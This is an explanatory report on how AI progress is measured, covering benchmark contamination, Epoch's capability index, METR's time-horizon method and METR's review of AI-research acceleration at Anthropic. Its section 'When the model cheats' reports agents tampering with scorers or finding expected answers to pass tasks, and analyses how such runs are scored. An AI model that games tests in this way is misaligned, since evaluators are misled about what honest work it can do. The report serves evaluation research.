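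Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't reveal training towards the test, in which a developer trains a model on many new tasks of the same form. The model may get better at fixing bugs that come with tests without improving as much at the rest of a programmer's job. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls it "benchmaxxing" when developers chase high scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. It also gives some evidence that models' skills are broader than this. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, and on MirrorCode they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

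Developers also choose which results to publish. If two equally good models take 20 noisy tests, each will lead on about ten, and a developer that publishes only the ten its model won will appear to be ahead everywhere. OpenAI's launch figures showed Astra ahead of its predecessor across a range of specialised tests. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own set of tests, found that the overall score had not changed and that Astra did worse on several tests, including customer support and scientific programming.

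Live Science reports that a draft of the launch announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers took the change as a sign that OpenAI had rerun tests to get the best result. Both figures match ARC Prize's results, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. The published score is therefore genuine, but it is the best of six settings, and a fair comparison would also use the older model's best score from six settings.

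### Are tests that can set an upper bound running out?

AI companies have argued that their models are safe to release because the models failed certain tests. A model that can't do the easier parts of a dangerous task presumably can't do the whole task. This argument works only if there are tests that the model still fails, and some safety researchers believe that such tests are running out. They expect that by mid-2027, at the current pace, no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

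Benchmarks made of long tasks take a lot of work to build. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, to establish how long people need, takes 3,200 hours. Building the test also takes months, during which models may learn to pass it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) describes a cycle in which better models and probable contamination saturate each benchmark, creating demand for a harder one. METR's time-horizon tasks are also becoming saturated.

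After Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated research, the company had to rely on opinion. It asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a developer's survey of its staff than a test they can inspect.

In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks there, are more optimistic. Burnham argues that even a test that models pass on the day it comes out is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He adds that if someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a practical task and it fails, that task could be the start of a new benchmark. Adamczewski expects people to pay for more expensive tests because knowing what AI can do becomes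 more valuable as it improves. He also favours tasks that can be made much harder. MirrorCode's programs can in principle range from ten lines to tens of millions, though he says that models had mastered many of its early tasks before its release.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual formula for reasoning benchmarks as obsolete. Most of these tests used only text, took experts a few hours at most, were easy to mark and contained only problems that experts could solve. Dropping any of these conditions leaves room for harder tests. For example, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right.

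*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. It could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had published a solution. Once a solution is published, later models could memorise it, so the set will need new problems.

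These replies address the worry about safety less well than the worry about measuring progress. Models will probably keep failing some tests for some time, but to show that a model is safe, a company needs failures that bear on the danger in question. A model that can prove only two of 68 open conjectures may still be able to break into a computer network. The company also has to show that the model failed because it lacked the ability. Sol's score of 7.8% would have been a misleading upper bound, because two harness settings tripled its score on the public games. Models that learned during use would make the problem worse, because they could fail a test before release and pass it afterwards. Epoch tests for such learning by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and had found little or no improvement by August 2026.

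## Joining many benchmarks into one long series

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend over many years. ARC-AGI-3, for example, lasted about nine months before a model got a perfect score with one of its two harnesses. New, hard tests can't separate older models. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. A forecaster therefore has to combine tests to compare models from 2022 with models from 2026. Simply appending one test's scores to another's doesn't work, because 40% on a hard test may take more ability than 90% on an easy one.

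*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put models and tests on one scale, even if no model has been run on all the tests. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research.

### One scale for models and tests

The method gives each model one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

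score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how fast scores climb as models improve. It is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to hard.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain in capability raises a score from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. Because the method counts these two rises as equal progress, it can register improvement on a nearly saturated test, but it also magnifies small scoring errors there.

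Models scored on more than one test link those tests together. Suppose a 2022 model scored 50% on an old test, a 2024 model scored 95% on the old test and 12% on a new one, and a 2026 model scored 50% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, the 2024 model is 2.9 units above the 2022 model and 2.0 units below the 2026 model. The oldest and newest models are therefore 4.9 units apart, although they have no test in common. Only the 2024 model links the two tests, so the distance depends on its scores. If it had scored 97% on the old test instead of 95%, the distance would be 5.5 units.

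Real data contain many such connections, so no single score matters much. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

The scores determine only relative distances. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. They didn't give the program any release dates or amounts of computing power, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, that isn't because the method assumed it would.

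The estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When nearly all models score close to zero, the data come from the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these tests are. The curve also runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%.

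### From units to points a year

GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to data that Epoch keeps up to date, and it uses an easier-to-read scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues put those two models at 1.81 and 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Epoch's estimates of the rate since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year.

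A single rate for the whole period hides an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues allowed the slope of the trend line to change once, the fit put the change in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 (roughly 8 and 16 points). Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date, just before reasoning models arrived, because it was the worst case for their method.

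The trend also doesn't show what causes it. Ho and colleagues estimate that if the computing power used for training stopped growing, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year. If so, progress would slow by almost half, but their range of 0.1 to 0.5 covers anything from a near standstill to hardly any slowdown.

A bend in the line is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data. With moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But on data with no acceleration, it still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. In the real data, the rate increased 1.95-fold in April 2024, just below the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm.

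### Testing for acceleration on unseen data

A more demanding test is whether a curve that bends upward predicts later results better than a straight line. A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data well, but it will predict badly if it has fitted noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

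Epoch compared eight candidate curves. One was a straight line, another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five bent upward continuously, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

For each measure, Epoch fitted the curves to early data only and checked their predictions against all the later data. For the capabilities index, the early data ended in June 2024. Epoch then added one result at a time, refitting the curves after each, until the end of the series. It judged the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the next six months. Because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only main numbered releases or by filling in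 the days between records. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on work like WeirdML's, which allows few attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

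Three of the four measures agree, but they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. FrontierMath scores go into both the capabilities index and the mathematics index, and Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its time horizon well. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

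The test was also not completely blind, because Epoch drew up its list of curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have changed the trend. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. Several curves that keep bending upward also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate of growth. Two straight lines imply that the acceleration is over, while a hyperbola implies that it has barely begun, so the choice of curve matters little for the next six months but a great deal for a forecast of 2030.

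### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public data can't show whether progress has sped up again inside a company. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free tokens and access to models.

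Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and its spending on running agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

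METR's overall judgement of about a doubling on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3, is less precise than this interval. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports some of the reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR also thinks its figure could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

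A confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores, but not for the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, says that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae, METR guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of it, but stresses how uncertain this estimate is. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated how much faster the latest model made them, because one person's speedup is a poor guide to a company's and people had answered without much thought.

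Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right decision. METR could at least say which findings depended on redacted evidence, and it disclosed that its own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

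The twofold estimate is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a measurement that others can repeat. It is good testimony, since METR had the data, received no payment from Anthropic, and reached its own conclusions. But the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and most of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle near 2 is hidden, so it is hard to know how much confidence to place in it.

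### A steady frontier and a faster Anthropic

Epoch's public chart shows no such doubling, and Epoch still draws a single straight line through the record-holding models since September 2024. Both results can be right because they cover different sets of models over different periods.

Epoch tracks the best released model from any developer, while METR's main figure is about one company. A company that was behind can speed up without moving the frontier. Suppose a developer starts five points behind a frontier that rises 14 points a year, and its own improvement goes from 10 points a year to 19. Its rate has gone up 1.9-fold, but it will take a year to catch up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR reportedly considered that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models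 to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also had scores for unreleased models. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. If companies always released a model five months after training it, the public chart would eventually show the same acceleration, five months late. The gap between the public chart and one that includes unreleased models would widen only if the delay grew or companies withheld their best models. An analyst who combines both kinds of model has to date them the same way, because dating old models by their release and new ones by the end of their training would make the last part of the line too steep.

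The choice of baseline can also make progress seem to accelerate. Epoch's two lines rise 6 and 14 points a year, so a baseline period split evenly between them averages about 10, ignoring the jump between the lines. If progress then continued at 14, it would seem to have sped up 1.4-fold, although the rate had not changed since 2024. This can't explain all of a 1.9-fold increase, but it could explain a good part of it if the baseline reaches back to 2023. METR's judgement of a twofold increase uses a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes less of the slow period.

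Someone forecasting what the public will be able to use next year should therefore start from the public line. Despite the redactions, METR's estimate is more relevant to a regulator worried about what a company can do before release.

### What a point is worth

All of these rates assume that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which nobody has shown. Critics call this the y-axis problem. Physicists can define temperature independently of any thermometer, but AI capability has no independent definition against which to check the index. The index's zero is also arbitrary, so GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't mean it is 19% more capable than GPT-4, which scored 126.

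The logistic curve determines the size of each step, making a rise from 95% to 98% equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give somewhat different distances. That would probably change the overall shape only a little, but a claim such as "twice as fast" depends on the ratio of two slopes, so it is more sensitive to how much the scale stretches at the top.

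The choice of unit can greatly change how progress looks. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is its capability. By this formula, a year's gain of 0.55 units lets models do tasks 7.6 times as long. The same models therefore form a straight line on a chart of capability and a steep upward curve on a chart of time horizon. People can see steady progress or an explosion, depending on the chart, without disagreeing about any fact.

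Stretching the scale doesn't affect some comparisons. If one developer takes eight months to match another's score, the delay is still eight months, and the models stay in the same order.

The benchmarks are another source of distortion, because people design new ones to separate the models of the day. If progress slowed while new tests covered narrower ranges of difficulty, scores on those tests would still rise quickly, which could hide the slowdown. The method can correct for this through the slopes, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape. Otherwise, a change in how people build tests could be mistaken for a change in AI. This could affect several measures at once, which is another reason not to treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

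Combining many abilities into one number also loses information. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Several of Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch analyzed nearly the same data and found that two patterns explained most of the differences between scores. The first was general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

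A single number still predicts scores reasonably well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average. But the number depends on which benchmarks go into it and how their questions are grouped. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. An index with more vision tests and fewer mathematics tests would give different rates of progress, and nobody knows which mixture best represents the work people want AI to do.

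### Joining two versions of one test

The correction of FrontierMath raised the same problem on a smaller scale. When a new version replaces an old one, analysts need to know how scores on the two correspond. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two such links. He had set out to forecast AI milestones from trends in training compute, but only seven of the 62 systems he selected had both an estimate of their training compute and a METR time horizon, so he audited the evidence instead.

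METR had measured seven of the systems with both its original set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, and its revised set, 1.1. If the revision had made every horizon longer or shorter by the same percentage, a line relating the new horizons to the old ones on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, four doublings on the old tasks, a 16-fold increase, would be about 4.8 doublings on the new ones, or a 28-fold increase. A doubling time of six months would shrink to five without any change in the models. Attaching the new results to the old chart without adjustment would therefore make progress seem to speed up.

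His other link shows how much the result can depend on the analyst's choice of scale. MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with different questions that require more reasoning and have more answer options. For six models with scores on both, the slope was 0.98 on a logistic scale, 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on a plain logarithmic scale. Depending on the scale, an analyst could report that the two tests are nearly interchangeable apart from a shift, or that progress on one is about twice as fast as on the other. The logistic scale makes more sense for scores that must fall between 0% and 100%, but that alone doesn't prove it right.

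Links based on six or seven models are also too small to reliably detect differences in slope below about 25%. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, if their scores were spread out like those of the models he had. Fewer would be enough if testers deliberately chose models from across the whole range of scores.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those results share tasks and methods, so they are not independent confirmations of each other, and an error in the tasks could affect all of them. The 73% describes Costa's collection, not AI evaluation as a whole. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he describes his data as an audit sample, not a census. He chose systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's results, which would be expected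 to raise METR's share. The Epoch index, with 38 benchmarks in its 2025 version, depends much less on any one group's tasks.

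## Measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon expresses AI ability as the time a skilled person would need for the same task. This unit is more familiar than a point on the Epoch index, which has no meaning outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, and its chart became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI is improving exponentially. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit it with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

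### From timed engineers to a trend line

METR starts with a set of software tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a program to sort data into categories. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the solution and a program that scores the solution. People and AI agents get the same setup.

METR then times software engineers, usually over about four attempts per task. It keeps the attempts that pass scoring and takes the geometric mean of their times, so if one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used a value set by an expert.

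Each agent attempts the tasks, often several times each, and the scorer records every success and failure. METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the length of the task. If *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the same logistic curve as in the Epoch index. A task exactly as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to a simple rule about the odds:

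*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

If *β* is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. A model with a four-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

The Epoch index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of all the models. METR's method differs mainly in measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so one model's horizon doesn't depend on how other models did. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a dozen variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

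The last step is to plot the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date and fit a straight line. On this scale a straight line means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. METR's line is also fitted to the models released between these two.

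### What four hours refers to

The four hours in a "four-hour horizon" are the time a person takes to do the task. METR doesn't count how long the agent takes, which may be ten minutes or all night.

Repeated runs suggest that a model with a four-hour horizon, meaning a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks, tends to succeed consistently on some of those tasks and fail consistently on others. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of an AI's runs on one task had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that METR's kind of curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Running a failed task again is therefore less useful than it would be if every run had a 50% chance of success.

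Agents can also manage some tasks far longer than their horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher points out that agents did better on the browser and the C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, than a naive reading of their horizons would suggest. These projects had unusually clear goals, so they are better evidence about the longest tasks that agents can sometimes manage than about typical ones.

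### Success rates above 50%

In May 2026, METR's chart reached 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, and some commentators said the model had broken the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a model only has to succeed half the time to reach that figure. METR also publishes time horizons at an 80% success rate, and Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours, according to Naam.

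Those two values are enough to calculate *β*. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (16/4)^*β* = 4 and *β* is 1. The formula then gives a horizon for any other success rate. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, for which *β* is about 0.58. The Opus 4.5 figures are older, were measured on METR's original tasks, and come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% and 80% rows are METR's estimates, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

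| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 16 h |
| 80% | 27 min | 4 h |
| 90% | 7 min | 1 h 47 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 51 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 10 min |

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, because METR considers its tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably. If the true 50% horizon is higher and the 80% horizon is correct, the curve is shallower and the 99% horizon is below ten minutes.

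Opus 4.5's two values may not support The Decoder's conclusion that the model's strength is mainly in longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each model its own *β*, with a version in which all models share one. On tasks left out of the fit, the shared version predicted success better on 11 of 12 measures. Much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is therefore probably noise, and an error in *β* has its largest effect at the bottom of the table.

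The choice of curve matters even more. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and compares the resulting curve with an exponential one, in which success falls by the same proportion with every extra minute of human time. This is the compounding of errors described earlier. The two curves gave similar 50% horizons and ranked the models in much the same order. But with an exponential curve, the 99% horizon is always 1.4% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 4 minutes, instead of the 7 seconds given by METR's curve.

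METR's tasks can't show which is right. One percent of the 228 tasks is about two, so a couple of faulty scorers could hide the difference between a model that succeeds 99% of the time and one that always does. Marcus is right that the tasks can still be used to measure progress at an 80% success rate, and he also suggests 95%. Measuring a 99% horizon credibly would require a different test, with many more short tasks and very careful scoring.

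He goes too far in saying that a 50% graph does not address reliability "at all". Witkin, who is even more critical of METR's work, acknowledges in *Against the METR graph* that the 80% figures have improved at a similar rate. Mythos Preview completed four-hour tasks 80% of the time only months after the best available model could complete them about half the time. Reliability on tasks of a given length has therefore improved quickly, at least up to 80%.

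### Seven months, 89 days or 3.6 months

METR has published different doubling times for the length of tasks that AI can complete. It originally estimated about seven months, for models since 2019. In January 2026, it gave 89 days for models since 2024. In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 with a seven-month doubling time, 17 with 89 days, and 10 with 3.6 months.

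The estimates of seven months and 89 days differ mostly because they start from different years. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January revision, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The 196-day figure, about six and a half months, is close to the original estimate. It is longer than the other two because it averages the slower growth of the earlier years with the faster growth that followed.

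The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first report had already raised the possibility of a doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported it. The estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are also uncertain, because some of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time.

The tasks also changed between the estimates. The January revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and METR attributed most of the changes in individual models' horizons to the new tasks and to random noise. Costa's comparison of the two sets suggests that the revision itself made the trend line somewhat steeper.

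For the November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary also says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but that figure is closer to the newer estimates than to the original estimate of seven months.

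The change in doubling time from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) is not good evidence of a slowdown. Over two years, the two rates lead to horizons that differ by about one and a half doublings. The uncertainty in a single recent model's horizon can be more than twice that large, and the new estimate uses different tasks and newer models.

Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the Epoch index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had measured. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This rough check also points to a recent doubling time nearer four months than seven, though it is not independent, because the rule comes from METR's own horizons.

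### Too few long tasks

METR's 95% confidence interval for the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval strongly affects any growth rate calculated from recent models. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 3 hours. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours six months later, the horizon doubled every three months. If it was 5 hours, the doubling time was eight months, and if it was 66 hours, about six weeks. This calculation treats GPT-5's horizon as exact, though it is also uncertain. Lee is right that Opus 4.6 alone could not show whether progress had sped up.

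The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Estimating where the curve falls to 50% success requires both successes and failures. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, a 20-hour horizon and a 60-hour horizon fit the results about equally well.

METR's original set had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the January version has 31. In a simplified case, all the long tasks are equally long, *β* is 1 and a model passes half of them in one attempt each. With 14 tasks, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is then 23% to 77%, and the horizons at the two ends differ by a factor of 11. With 31 tasks, they differ by a factor of nearly 5. The real gain in precision is smaller if some of the added tasks resemble each other.

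More long tasks would help further, but they are hard to make. The METR researcher who wrote about underestimating AI thought colleagues might struggle to build similar new tasks that could measure agents' horizons through the end of 2026. The longer tasks in the November update reduce the shortage, but they rely more on estimates of how long people would need.

A chart can also be missing models that METR hasn't measured. In its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it.

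### Whose four hours?

METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that METR understood that an expert in the task's field could be faster, by an estimated factor of up to ten. A four-hour horizon could then correspond to as little as 24 minutes of an expert's time. This difference matters to a company deciding whether to give its experts' work to an agent.

The gap matters less for the trend if it is the same for all tasks. Dividing every horizon by ten lowers the whole line by 3.3 doublings, about a year of progress at the November rate, but doesn't change its slope.

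If the gap between METR's times and expert times grows with task length, the slope changes. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for 16-hour tasks. A rise from one minute to 16 hours would then be 9.9 doublings in METR's times but only 6.6 in expert time, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 5.4 months. The 29% of tasks without usable human times are a concern because they are probably mostly long tasks, which fewer people finish. If so, estimates matter most at the end of the chart where the newest models are.

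METR's procedure can also underestimate how long a task takes people. It counts only successful attempts, so it leaves out the slowest people if they gave up. If half the engineers failed a task, the measured time is probably shorter than a typical engineer would need to succeed.

Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, made up of the researchers' peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers or transform the economy. His criticism of the human times casts more doubt on the hours METR reports than on the trend. A tenfold error would mislead anyone who took the hours literally, but even if it affected only the newer model's result, it would account for only part of the 180-fold rise between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

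### When the model cheats

An agent cheats on a task when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scorer. In June 2026, METR reported that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, and warned that the figures were not robust.

Counting a cheating run as a failure gives the lowest horizon, counting it as a success gives the highest, and leaving it out gives a figure in between. The range can be very wide even when most runs are honest. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 40 honest successes, 20 honest failures and 40 cheating runs. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating runs are left out and 80% if cheating counts as success. With *β* at 1, the corresponding horizons are 11, 32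 and 64 hours.

Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for estimating how much honest work to expect from an agent. But it can underestimate what the agent is capable of, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Leaving those runs out avoids this, but makes the agent look better than it is if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it. Counting cheating as success measures what an agent can get past an automatic scorer, which is rarely what people mean by completing a task.

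For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 11-hour figure also has the advantage of falling within the range of METR's tasks, which went up to about 30 hours at the time. The 71-hour and 270-hour figures both depend on extending the curve beyond the longest tasks the model attempted. At the November rate, the gap between 11 and 270 hours equals about 17 months of progress.

Scoring cheating the same way for every model makes the horizons comparable, but cheating still affects the trend. If newer models cheat more often, progress looks slower when cheating counts as failure and faster when it counts as success. A trend line would be easier to interpret if each model's rate of cheating were reported with it.

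### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's chart, a rise in task length from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first rise is much easier than the second. They used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, up to Mythos Preview.

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship. They gave each AI an ability *α* and each task a difficulty *θ*, and modelled success as

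log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *βθ*

The difficulty *θ* has three parts. The first depends on human time through a spline, a flexible curve that is constrained never to go down. The second is an adjustment shared by all tasks in a family, and the third is the task's own deviation. The model also treats repeated runs of one AI on one task as partly redundant, because their outcomes often agree. An AI's horizon is the human time at which it has an even chance of completing a new task.

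The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are, on average, almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. A slightly better model can therefore improve its success rate on all of these tasks at once, which raises its horizon from a few minutes to 15 or more. A model needs to improve much more to raise its horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

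To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their model did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

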